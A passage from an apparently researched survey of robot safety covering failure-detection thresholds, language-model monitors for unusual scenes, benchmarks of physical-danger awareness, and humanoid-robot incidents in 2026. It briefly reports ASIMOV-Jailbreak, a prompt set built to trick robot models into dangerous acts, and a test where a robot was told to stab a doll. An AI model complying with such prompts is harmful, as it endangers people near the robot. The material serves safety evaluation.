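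With n scores from successful runs and an allowed false-alarm rate a, the threshold is the score with rank

k = (n + 1)(1 − a), rounded up,

counting from the smallest. For n = 50 and a = 0.1, this gives 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, so the threshold is the 46th smallest score.

Suppose the robot completes another successful run and the 51 runs are exchangeable, meaning that changing their order leaves their joint probability the same. Then, leaving ties aside, the new run's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 51. To exceed the threshold, it must be higher than at least 46 of the other scores, so its rank must be from 47 to 51. The probability of this is 5/51, or about 9.8%. In general, the probability is 1 − k/(n + 1), which is never more than a.

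FAIL-Detect and SAFE use a threshold that varies during the run, because the failure score is higher at some stages than at others, even in successful runs. Both methods rank runs by the score's largest deviation from the average for successful runs, so the reasoning is much the same as for a fixed threshold.

As with the safety filter, a lower limit requires more recordings. A 5% limit requires at least 19 runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 and takes the highest score as the threshold. Sentinel's threshold for the chair task came from ten runs, which cannot guarantee a limit below 1/11, or 9.1%, so its nominal 5% limit is not guaranteed.

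The 9.8% is also an average over all the sets of 50 runs an engineer might have recorded. A single set can give a threshold that is too low. There is about a 43% chance that the threshold's true false-alarm rate is above 10%, and about an 11% chance that it is above 15%.

### Missed failures

The calculation uses only successful runs, so it does not limit how many failures the alarm misses. An alarm that never sounds meets any false-alarm target. An alarm that sounds at random in 10% of runs meets a 10% target, but catches only 10% of failures. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that limiting missed failures would also require calibrating on failed runs.

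*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents VLA-TUG, a detector that uses internal features, as SAFE does, but learns only from the part of each failed run before the failure. A language model processes the recordings and marks when each failure began, which costs about one cent per failed run. The detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp.

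The engineer sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures that the alarm must catch before or as they begin. A statistical test looks for thresholds that meet both targets with 90% confidence. If it finds none, it rejects the detector as not good enough, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets.

On familiar tasks, the threshold met both the false-alarm target and the detection target in every experiment where the test found one. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of such experiments and the detection target in 57% to 90%. An ordinary conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in at most 21% of experiments on new tasks.

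VLA-TUG improves on SAFE, but its lead on the real robot is very small. Podolinsky and colleagues score early detection at false-alarm rates up to 40%. A perfect detector would score 100, and one that sounded at random at the start of a run would score 20. On new real tasks, VLA-TUG scored 25.8 and a version of SAFE scored 25.1. In simulation, with an entirely new skill, the scores were 39.0 and 30.1.

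### When the new situation is unlike the old ones

Exchangeability fails when a new situation differs from the calibration runs in a way that affects the scores, as an unforeseen situation may well do. SAFE's false-alarm rate on new tasks exceeded the target on three of the five benchmarks that Gu and colleagues used. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set a similar detector to a 5% false-alarm rate and measured 26.5% on tasks it had not seen. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that wear and sensor drift can have the same effect over time.

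The robot's response to its own alarm can also change the data. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) tests a controller that replans more often when its uncertainty score is high, so more of its decisions occur in situations that produce high scores. Scores were supposed to exceed the threshold at most 10% of the time, but they did so 15.6% of the time in ordinary runs and 33.3% of the time when the controller reacted to them.

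The alarm's scores can also stay normal in an unforeseen situation. When the robot puts the plastic bowl on the hot plate, its successive plans may agree and the kitchen may look familiar, so the alarm may not go off.

Recalibrating a failure detector is one way to deal with changed conditions, and it helped in Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, many detectors flagged most of the successful runs in the changed settings as failures. Thresholds set from runs in the changed settings worked better, but they required 17 to 20 successful runs there. Collecting those runs is practical after a lasting change, such as a new set of towels, but none exist when a situation occurs for the first time.

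*SAFECAST* (2026) instead changes the training and calibration data so that the alarm is more reliable when conditions change. This broadens what counts as familiar, but someone still has to think of the variations.

Thresholds can also change during a run. When Xu and colleagues gave Sentinel's consistency check a threshold that varied with time, its accuracy or speed improved in 13 of 16 comparisons. On the nut task, which takes about 151 steps, the average alarm came at step 119 instead of step 352. But when the robot had to move a drinks can with the camera raised, accuracy fell from 26% to 5%. Such a threshold also relies on the task proceeding at its usual pace, which may not happen in an unfamiliar kitchen. Xu and colleagues also suggest adjusting the allowed false-alarm rate during operation, but have not tested this.

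Combining alarms has better support, as Sentinel's results show. But if either of two alarms can stop the robot, their false-alarm rates can add up, from 5% each to as much as 10% together. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires two signs at once, an unusual observation and uncertainty about the next movement. It caught 91% of failures. When either sign was enough, it caught all of them but very often gave false alarms. Requiring both signs risks missing an unforeseen danger, because a policy that is confidently wrong shows no uncertainty.

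### What the robot does after an alarm

After an alarm, the robot can try again, hand control to a person, or stop if stopping is safe. *RoboBRIDGE* (2026) halts the robot, diagnoses the problem and chooses the smallest correction likely to work, such as repeating the movement, calculating a new path or making a new plan. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) hands control to a stronger policy that needs too much computation to run all the time.

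Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tested whether acting on an alarm helps. They saved the state of a simulated robot at regular intervals, then returned to each saved state many times and tried different responses. Of 66 failed runs, only 14 had a saved state from which the policy had at least an even chance of success if it simply continued. A short scripted recovery, in which the robot paused, put down what it was holding and backed away, raised that number to 33. But for a policy with artificially noisy movements, the same script reduced the number from 51 to 41 out of 87.

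They also calculated when it is worth stopping a run and starting again. A correct alarm avoids the rest of an attempt that would fail, while a false one discards an attempt that would have succeeded and requires a reset. With two strong policies that failed in 11% to 14% of runs, even a detector that recognised every failure at once would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. For a real detector, which monitored lack of progress, the limit was about 1%, but its false alarm rate was 7%.

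These figures include only time and resets. In a home, a missed failure may also scald someone or break a vase. If each correct alarm also prevented damage equivalent to one reset, the same formula would raise the highest acceptable rate from 1% to about 11%. The alarm would then be worthwhile, provided it came early enough to prevent the damage.

Handing over to a person becomes difficult when failures are rare. Podolinsky and colleagues show how to work out the probability that an alarm is correct. If π is the share of runs that fail, β the share of failures the alarm catches and α the false-alarm rate, then

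P(failure | alarm) = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

If a robot fails in 5% of its tasks, and its alarm catches 80% of failures but also goes off in 10% of successful tasks, then about 30% of its alarms (0.04/0.135) are for real failures. If 10,000 such robots each did 20 tasks a day, people would receive 27,000 alarms a day, of which 19,000 would be false. They might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

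### Warning time

An alarm can prevent a failure only if enough time remains to respond. A cup that slips from a gripper 80 centimetres above the floor lands after 0.4 seconds. The policy in Podolinsky and colleagues' simulation makes one decision every 0.4 seconds, so a detector that runs at each decision might run only once during the fall. The vision-language model in Sentinel, Agia and colleagues' system, took 14 seconds on average to answer. They accept this delay because Sentinel uses the model for failures that develop slowly, and they say Sentinel detects failures as they occur rather than predicting them.

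Some newer studies count an alarm as an error if it comes too late. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) set the cutoff at the last moment when intervention can still help. *CheckVLA* requires that the corrected movement can begin before the failure becomes irreversible, so the time needed to compute that movement also counts.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' scripted recovery could have rescued 33 of the failed runs. In the median run, it had to start by step 64 of 220, but the alarm for lack of progress sounded at step 133 on average. Even randomly timed alarms came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often ended so early.

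To warn of failures earlier, *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts how the robot's next few movements will change the scene and calculates the risk before the robot makes them. In one simulated test, this moved the average alarm from 45% to 33% of the way through the run, counting missed failures as 100%. The prediction can be wrong for objects that behave unexpectedly, as the safety filter was with the M&M's bags.

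An early warning helps only if the robot can respond effectively. *Body and Soul* (2026) cites a study by Soddy and colleagues in which a detector predicted failures early, but none of four interventions reliably improved the outcome. In demonstrations by Podolinsky and colleagues, a robot that was about to miss a toy mushroom paused, moved its gripper towards the toy and grasped it. The team did not measure how often this works.

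A failure alarm that sounds after a cup has fallen is too late to save the cup, but it may still stop the robot from pouring tea where the cup stood.

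## Language models that judge unusual scenes

The alarms for learned skills may not go off when a robot puts a plastic bowl on a hot plate, because the movement itself looks normal. A person would notice the problem because they know that heat can melt plastic. Large language models have learned much of this kind of knowledge from text, so researchers have begun to use them to judge scenes that a robot's designers never described.

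### Right objects, wrong conclusion

A Tesla driving behind a truck that was carrying switched-off traffic lights recognised them correctly, but displayed a stream of traffic lights flying towards the car. Other Teslas have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies, in which every object is familiar but the combination misleads the robot.

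Component tests don't help much here, because the camera software worked correctly. Collecting examples doesn't help much either, because a thousand familiar objects form almost 500,000 pairs, and most of the unusual pairs will never appear in the training data.

### Describing the scene in words

Elhafsi and colleagues tested a language model as a monitor for a simulated car. Twice a second, an object detector listed the objects in the camera image and their locations. For each object, the model had to assess whether it was common on roads, whether it could influence the car, whether the car could drive safely near it and whether it could cause an unsafe manoeuvre. The instructions included worked examples, such as a pedestrian with a green balloon that the car might mistake for a green light.

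The car encountered 50 anomalies: stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, and oddities such as an elephant in the next lane. The table compares the language model with two conventional detectors.

| Method | Anomalies caught | False alarms in normal observations |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, with the object detector's description | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, with a correct description | 100% | 8% |
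| Uncertainty of the object detector | 30% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar appearance of the image | 48% | 21% |

The 92% detection rate is less impressive than it looks because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any moment while the anomaly was in view. If an anomaly stays in view for five observations, a monitor that raises alarms at random 22% of the time has a 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%, chance of catching it. At 8%, the chance is only 34%, so the result with correct descriptions is much stronger evidence. But even an 8% false-alarm rate means a false alarm about every six seconds.

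Most of the mistakes in the first row came from the object detector, which sometimes described an ordinary stop sign as a picture on a billboard.

In a second test, a simulated robot arm put coloured blocks into bowls while another object lay on the table. Some of these objects were misleading, such as a spatula with a square purple head beside purple blocks. The language model flagged 86% of the misleading objects and 16% of the neutral ones, which largely agrees with human judgement. But its warnings did not help predict failure. With a misleading object on the table, it flagged the scene in 83% of the runs that failed and 90% of those that succeeded. A language model can estimate what would confuse a person, but the arm's learned policy failed for different reasons. Even with nothing extra on the table, the policy failed in about 30% of runs, often with no visible cause.

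### A fast check and a slow answer

Running a large model on every image takes too long for a moving robot. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues therefore use two stages. A fast check runs all the time and only compares the scene with those the robot has handled before. If the scene resembles none of them, a slow model determines whether the difference matters and what the robot should do.

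For the fast check, a small language model converts the description of the scene into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for descriptions with similar meanings. The program compares the new embedding e with the stored embeddings eᵢ of earlier scenes:

score = −max (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The threshold lets 95% of the earlier scenes pass when each is compared with all the others. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses the same kind of check on ships and flags a scene if its closest match has a similarity below 0.7625. In a small test with artificial hazards, the check caught every hazard, with about 4% false alarms.

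At ten independent checks a second, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. In practice, false alarms come in clusters because successive images are similar, but the slow model still has to dismiss many of them.

Sinha and colleagues tested the fast check on the driving scenes from the earlier study. With a model of 7 billion parameters, it caught 95% of the anomalies and raised false alarms in 5% of normal scenes. GPT-4, judging each scene directly, caught 74%, with 19% false alarms. These figures assume correct scene descriptions. When the descriptions came from the object detector, the fast check's accuracy fell from 94% to 70%.

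On routes missing from the stored scenes, false alarms rose to 19%, and to 57% for a version that compared camera images instead of descriptions. A home robot would have the same problem after a family redecorates.

The slow model receives the description and a list of prepared fallbacks, and can choose a fallback or let the robot continue. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step in a test with written scenes for an air taxi, it chose a fallback for 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

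The slow model can only judge scenes that the fast check passes to it. Sinha and colleagues mention that a swarming flock of birds can look much like a single flying bird to the fast check. "Plastic bowl on the stove" may likewise be too similar to "pan on the stove" for the check to flag it.

### What the robot does while it waits

A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 metres while a model takes 2 seconds to answer. Suppose it is driving along a care-home corridor, and one of its fallbacks is to turn into a side room 1.5 metres ahead. If it keeps driving at the same speed, it will be half a metre past the door when the answer arrives. It might be able to back up, but not if somebody is walking behind it.

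If the robot instead brakes at 0.5 m/s² as soon as the alarm sounds, it stops after 2 seconds and 1 metre. The door is still half a metre ahead when the answer arrives.

Sinha and colleagues' controller works this out by planning a route to every available fallback at once. All these routes must begin with the same movements. If uᵢ(k) is the command for fallback i at step k, then

uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for all fallbacks i and j, and k = 0, 1, …, K,

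where K is the longest time the slow model may take, measured in steps. After that the routes may branch, but each has to reach its fallback within T steps. The controller doesn't need a rule about slowing down, since slowing down is usually the only way to keep all the routes open.

If the robot can reach at least one fallback at the start, the method is proven to keep at least one within reach and, within T + 1 steps of the alarm, to bring the robot to the one the slow model chooses. As with the safety filter for robot arms, the last valid plan always remains available. The controller can extend it by one step because the robot can stay at any fallback, such as the ground for a drone.

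In 500 simulated drone flights, the slow model took up to 1.5 seconds to answer, and the drone always reached the fallback the model chose. A planner that kept fallbacks open but flew on normally while waiting succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that looked for a route only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The comparison shows how much the waiting time matters. The 100% success rate follows from the design and doesn't measure whether the model chose the right fallback.

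The team also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. It went elsewhere when another drone was already on the box, and it landed as planned after an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the alarm. Recognising the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds. GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average to answer. GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds, long enough for a robot moving at 1 metre per second to travel 19 metres.

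A slow indoor robot can stop for that long if stopping is safe. The proof also assumes that the answer arrives within K steps, which no one can guarantee over a wireless network. Sinha and colleagues leave late answers to future work. The obvious solution is for engineers to choose a default fallback beforehand.

### Working out the dangers in advance

The same group later moved the slow reasoning to before the emergency. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which uses large models during normal operation to identify what could go wrong nearby and where the robot could then go. It stores the answers, so in an emergency the robot only has to compare its surroundings with them and plan a path.

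| Step on a real drone | When | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Find possible landing places | in advance | 5.8 s |
| List possible kinds of danger | in advance | 3.7 to 15.7 s, depending on the model |
| Set thresholds for them | in advance | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Check whether a place is dangerous | in the emergency | 0.01 s |
| Plan a safe path | in the emergency | 1.3 s |

The dangers on the list are broad, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS treats a place as dangerous if its description is closer in meaning to one of these dangers than almost all descriptions of known safe places are. By this measure, a person or a ladder alone is harmless, but a person on a ladder comes close to "worker injury", even if the robot has no earlier example of such an accident.

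On data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, the best version had a balanced accuracy of 90%. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reasoned about each description as they received it, reached 87% and 85%. But the 90% depended on one embedding model, and accuracy fell to 73% and 66% with two others. The model that did best in the construction room reached only 72% on descriptions of scenes at sea, where one of the others reached 97%. For each kind of building, an engineer would have to test several embedding models on examples of danger.

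FORTRESS also keeps a fixed distance from each danger, which works better around a stationary ladder than around a running child. People still write its general fallback strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof.

### How well models know physical danger

The main argument for language models is that they provide knowledge without anyone having to write it down as rules. Ertle's hand-written safety principles, for instance, had no rule against tidying away the walking frame beside an elderly woman's bed. If prompted, a language model would probably flag the risk that she might fall. The practical questions are how reliable this knowledge is and whether the robot acts on it.

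Sermanet and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the ASIMOV benchmark to measure the first of these. A model receives a situation, sometimes with an image, and an instruction, and must judge whether following the instruction would be desirable. Its score is how often it agrees with people. The team repeats the test with a robot constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language that the model must apply. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are a short example. The team also has a model amend constitutions automatically, and examines whether rules should be specific or universal. Specific rules are easier to apply but cover fewer situations, a problem they share with hazard lists.

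*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which tests models on written accounts of injuries, videos of injuries, and images with safety rules to follow. It draws on records of real injuries, about 500,000 of which are reported each year with a short account of what happened. These records are a good source of rare accidents because nobody had to imagine them. But they describe accidents that people had without robots, so accidents that only a robot would cause are probably missing. Generative models produced the images and videos, which may look tidier than a real kitchen.

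Google DeepMind has extended the benchmark with ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's movement software, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In the same announcement, the company calls Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans the robot's tasks, its safest robotics model so far and reports that it is better at stopping the robot when someone comes too close.

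In November 2026 the company followed with Gemini Robotics 2.5 and ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick a robot into doing something dangerous. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, the system withstood 98.8% of the 1,500 prompts when it used the large model Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 73.5% for ER 2. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* gives 99.5% and 82%. Both reports show a large improvement. By UA.News' figures, about 18 of the prompts still worked, compared with about 400 for ER 2.

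Resisting tricks is a different skill from noticing an accident. The more relevant figures for noticing accidents in kv.by's report are the 33% increase in tasks that robots completed safely near obstacles and the 43% increase near people. These increases are hard to judge without the starting rates, since a 43% rise could be from 20% to 29% or from 60% to 86%.

Outside tests of earlier systems gave worse results. Robocurve, which evaluates AI-controlled robots under real conditions, put a baby doll next to a baguette and told a robot to stab the object that wasn't the bread. Across its tests, robots exceeded the limit of acceptable risk in 27% of trials, according to Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii*. Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد* reports that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused to stab the doll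 but put a can on a lit stove and a tool in a toaster.

The can is very close to the salad bowl. Gemini 3.8 Flash would probably have answered a written question about cans and flames correctly. It seems to be harder to recognise the same danger in the middle of a task, when the instruction mentions only where to put something. Putting a can down is an ordinary action, unlike stabbing a baby, which is shocking in any wording.

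### Dangers that arise midway through a task

Many household dangers arise only after the robot receives its instruction. The robot can create a hazard itself, for example by heating oil and then going to fetch a plate. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests such cases in 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. It checks both the final state of the room and whether the robot dealt with each risk at the right step, because turning off the stove after a fire has started is too late to prevent it.

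The models tested in 2025 completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. Instructions to reason about safety at each step raised the safety score by 9.3% on average but lowered task success by 9.4%. General models have improved greatly since then, so the 40% figure is probably out of date. The trade-off between safety and task success may last longer, because a robot that looks for hazards at every step will mistake some harmless things for hazards.

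A model must also act on the dangers it notices. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes another benchmark, AGENTSAFE, in which even models that perceived the scene well almost never refused hazardous instructions. Most such tests still use household simulators, according to the review.

*HomeSafeBench* (2025) separates the two skills by having the robot only look for hazards. The robot moves through a simulated home and reports what it finds. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks with 3,000 hazards in five categories: fire, electric shock, falling objects, tripping and child safety. An inspection like this could be useful before a robot starts work in a new home, when it has plenty of time to process what it sees.

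### Delay

The most obvious objection to using these models during a task is that they may be too slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a monitor may take so long to diagnose a problem that it fails to prevent the collision.

Smaller and compressed models can answer much faster. Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, got a model with 7 billion parameters to answer in about half a second, some 50 times faster than before they optimised it. They compressed it by storing its numbers less precisely. Its ability to find anomalies depended critically on the compression method. With one common method, it still answered quickly but found only 10.6% of them. A manufacturer therefore has to test the compressed model that runs on the robot, not the original.

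Careful reasoning still takes a long time. The monitor in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre processor. This delay matters little for studying recordings, the monitor's intended use, but it is too long for a robot moving at walking pace, which could reach another room before the monitor finished.

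The best reply to the objection is to use the time differently. Sinha, Ganai and their colleagues do this by keeping fallbacks open or planning ahead. This works when the robot has a safe place to wait, but not when a cup is already falling and the robot needs a reflex.

### Confident mistakes

Adejumo and colleagues' monitor evaluates the car's action rather than the scene. It predicts what a good driver would do, using video that ends a moment before the outcome, and then compares this prediction with what the car did. For example, a good driver would not stop for a stop sign on a billboard or drive over a fire hose lying across the road. The same approach might catch the salad bowl error. The model would first predict where the dishes should go, without seeing the robot's plan, and then compare its answer with the robot's planned location, the stove top.

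The monitor judged 83% of 235 computer-generated clips correctly, compared with 74.5% for a model that judged each video in one step. A closely related version caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard that looked unusual. Those failures are more dangerous than needless reactions, and they are what a monitor for unforeseen situations is supposed to catch.

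A wrong answer does less damage if the model reports low confidence in it. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 34,912 moments from recorded robot journeys as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen classified them best overall, and its stated confidence most reliably indicated whether it was right. But InternVL gave better early warnings in several set-ups, so a monitor chosen for its classification accuracy may recognise danger correctly but too late.

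Designers can also limit the harm from a model's confident mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' system, the language model only chooses from a short list of options, and a conventional controller carries out the choice, much as the decision module in Simplex switches to a trusted controller. If the model wrongly judges a danger harmless, the robot is about as badly off as it would be without a monitor. If it wrongly chooses a fallback, the robot usually just loses time, but the fallback can also endanger people, for example when a drone lands in a crowded field.

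Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Having several helps in a collision, because a force limit works whatever the language model outputs. For the bowl on the stove, the language model may be the only safeguard, because no force limit or distance sensor reacts to melting plastic.

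### When the camera is wrong

A language model can only reason about what the camera software reports. In the driving tests, giving the model correct descriptions eliminated all the missed anomalies and most of the false alarms. More worryingly, in Robocurve's tests, blurring the robots' camera images raised the share of trials above the risk limit from 27% to 88%. In a kitchen, steam or a greasy fingerprint on the lens could have a similar effect.

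Newer models take in images directly, so they avoid the loss of detail in a written list, but blur is still a problem. Older methods are useful alongside them. In Elhafsi and colleagues' study, the conventional detector that measured uncertainty detected 80% of the object detector's mistakes, while the language model detected 9%, with similar rates of false alarms. A simple program can also measure blur. If a robot can't see clearly, it can stop and ask for someone to clean its camera, without reasoning about what might be in front of it.

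### Answers that change with the wording

Elhafsi and colleagues found two scenes that the model classified differently when they listed the same objects in a different order. In one, it classified a stop sign on a billboard as normal until they changed the order. The order of the list has nothing to do with the danger, so a safety engineer would find this hard to accept in any other component.

Language models still sometimes mistake pictures of hazards for physical ones. When Adejumo and colleagues added an instruction to distinguish the two, the accuracy of the one-step monitor rose from 62.1% to 74.5%. They acknowledge that part of the gain may be luck, because they tried more than 30 wordings on the same clips and kept the best.

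A manufacturer can make the monitor's behaviour easier to test by fixing the wording of the question before testing and never changing it afterwards. It could also ask the same question in several ways and treat disagreement as a warning. This catches answers that depend on the phrasing, but it takes several times as much computation and, like an ensemble of networks, cannot catch errors caused by a gap that all the answers share.

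### Robots that ask which bowl

Sometimes the robot can't know the right answer, because it depends on what somebody wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to put a bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls, one of them metal. Guessing wrong could damage the microwave or start a fire. The paper's system, KnowNo, has the robot ask for help instead of guessing.

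In KnowNo, a language model proposes several possible next steps and gives each a probability. KnowNo keeps the steps whose probability is above a threshold, which it sets by conformal prediction from earlier examples with known answers. If one step remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks for help.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.35 and everything else less than 0.1. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", that option might have received 0.93, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. With a 90% target, the right option stays on the list in at least 90% of cases on average, as long as new instructions resemble the earlier examples.

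With this method, the number of questions the robot asks depends on how good its model is. If the model spreads its probabilities evenly, the robot has to ask all the time, while a better model can meet the same target with fewer questions. The designer also has to choose the target. Ninety per cent is fine for choosing a mug but far too low for medicine, and a stricter target means more questions.

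Developers have since begun testing whether robot models ask for help. ASIMOV-Agentic measures this directly, and Știrile ProTV reports Google's claim that Gemini Robotics 2.5 can ask a person when necessary. A useful score would have to count needless questions as well as missing ones, since a robot could otherwise score perfectly for caution by asking about everything.

KnowNo also deals with uncertainty about the instruction, which is only part of the danger. If the only bowl on the counter is metal, the instruction is clear. The model may then give that bowl a probability of 0.95, and the robot will put it in the microwave without asking.

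## Humanoid robots in public places and the safety standards for them

The humanoid robots that performed in Chinese malls and parks in 2026 often lacked the caution of a robot that asks a person when it is unsure. Once an operator started a dance or martial-arts routine, the robot carried it out even if a child was in the way. Three incidents that year attracted wide attention. Most reports of them rely on short videos, and the reports disagree on several points.

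### A kick on Children's Day

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performed martial arts for a crowd of children at an amusement park in Urumqi, Xinjiang, China. 星岛头条 (Sing Tao Headline) reported in *机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童* (2026) that the robot kept advancing as it punched and kicked, then turned and kicked a boy of about six in the stomach. He doubled over in pain, but a parent later said he was all right.

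The Liberty Times' *中國兒童節驚魂！* (2026) reports that the park's manager was operating the robot and that there was no cordon. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* says the robot was probably a G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree, and lists the cause of the kick as not established. Sing Tao Headline reports that the robot then stopped and backed away, while Particle News' *humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in xinjiang* reports that it regained its balance and carried on. The park hung up when a newspaper called, and the local authorities gave no explanation.

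Since a person was in control, the incident is not evidence that a learned policy failed. It does show how much depends on the distance to the spectators, and the distance they need depends mainly on how long the robot takes to stop. Suppose its leg reaches 0.7 metres, it advances at 0.5 m/s, and a child walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, a speed that safety engineers commonly assume for people approaching a machine. If the robot needs t seconds to stop, the child must be at least

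0.7 + (0.5 + 1.6) × t metres

away when someone presses the button. That is 2.8 metres if the robot stops within a second and 7 metres if it takes three.

Some robots may be unable to stop promptly. In March 2026, four humanoids performed in a mall in Linyi, in eastern China. Staff had put up a cordon and told people to keep back, but a boy crossed it and a robot's leg hit him during a martial-arts sequence. Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) quotes the rental company as saying that the robot could not promptly break off a performance after receiving the command. Even an attentive operator can do little with such a robot except keep people away from it.

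The force of the Urumqi kick is uncertain. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, puts a G1's kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. This seems low. If a foot with an effective mass of 2 kilograms moves at 4 m/s and stops in 0.02 seconds, the average force is 2 × 4 / 0.02 = 400 newtons. In 2016, ISO, the international standards body, published limits for robots working beside adults. These limits, which were not meant for children, allow a steady force of 110 newtons on the abdomen and 65 on the face.

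### Thrashing on the floor in Beijing

In August 2026, a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing fell on its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) reports that the robot's remote-control connection had failed and that several engineers struggled to restrain it. According to a column in Mint, they had to pin it down to switch it off. Neither report mentions an injury.

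Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) attributes the movements to a technical malfunction rather than to the robot acting independently. It is still unclear who made the robot and why losing a connection would make its limbs move. The balance software may have kept moving them to get the robot back on its feet, or a stored routine may have kept running.

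Wireless connections often fail, so designers should have foreseen this fault. The watchdog on the RoboX tour-guide robots stopped the motors when its signal failed to arrive. Stopping the motors would make a standing humanoid fall, but one already on its back can't fall any further. A tilt sensor could cut the power once the torso has been flat for more than a few seconds, which would give the robot time to get up by itself first.

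The same rule might have helped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May. According to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026), a performing robot tripped, fell and then threw kung-fu kicks at the performers around it.

### A developer loses the remote control

On 7 September 2026, in Shaoxing in eastern China, a humanoid robot kicked the remote control out of its operator's hand. *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (adn Noticias, 2026) describes a video of the incident. The man started a program, and a few seconds later the robot moved quickly towards him and kicked. He dodged another kick and picked up the control, and the robot finished with what looked like a martial-arts bow. The man was unhurt.

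ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) reports that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences designed the robot to imitate human movements. RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) reports that the developers blamed the kicks on faulty feedback in the control system or a badly calibrated motion sensor. But Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* reports that they had not announced any cause. The bow suggests a third possibility, that the kicks were part of the routine and the operator was standing in the way.

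Whatever the cause, the incident exposed a weakness of hand-held controls. A robot that kicks an operator standing close to it can make them lose the controls they need to stop it. A second person with a separate stop button, out of the robot's reach, would solve this problem.

Videos alone rarely show who or what was controlling a robot. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking movements until staff stepped in. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) points out that the robot's programming, its contact sensors or a remote operator could each explain this.

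### Other injuries and an official finding

The worst injury in these reports happened in November 2025, when a robot at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China, kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* (2026). The incident became widely known only the following August.

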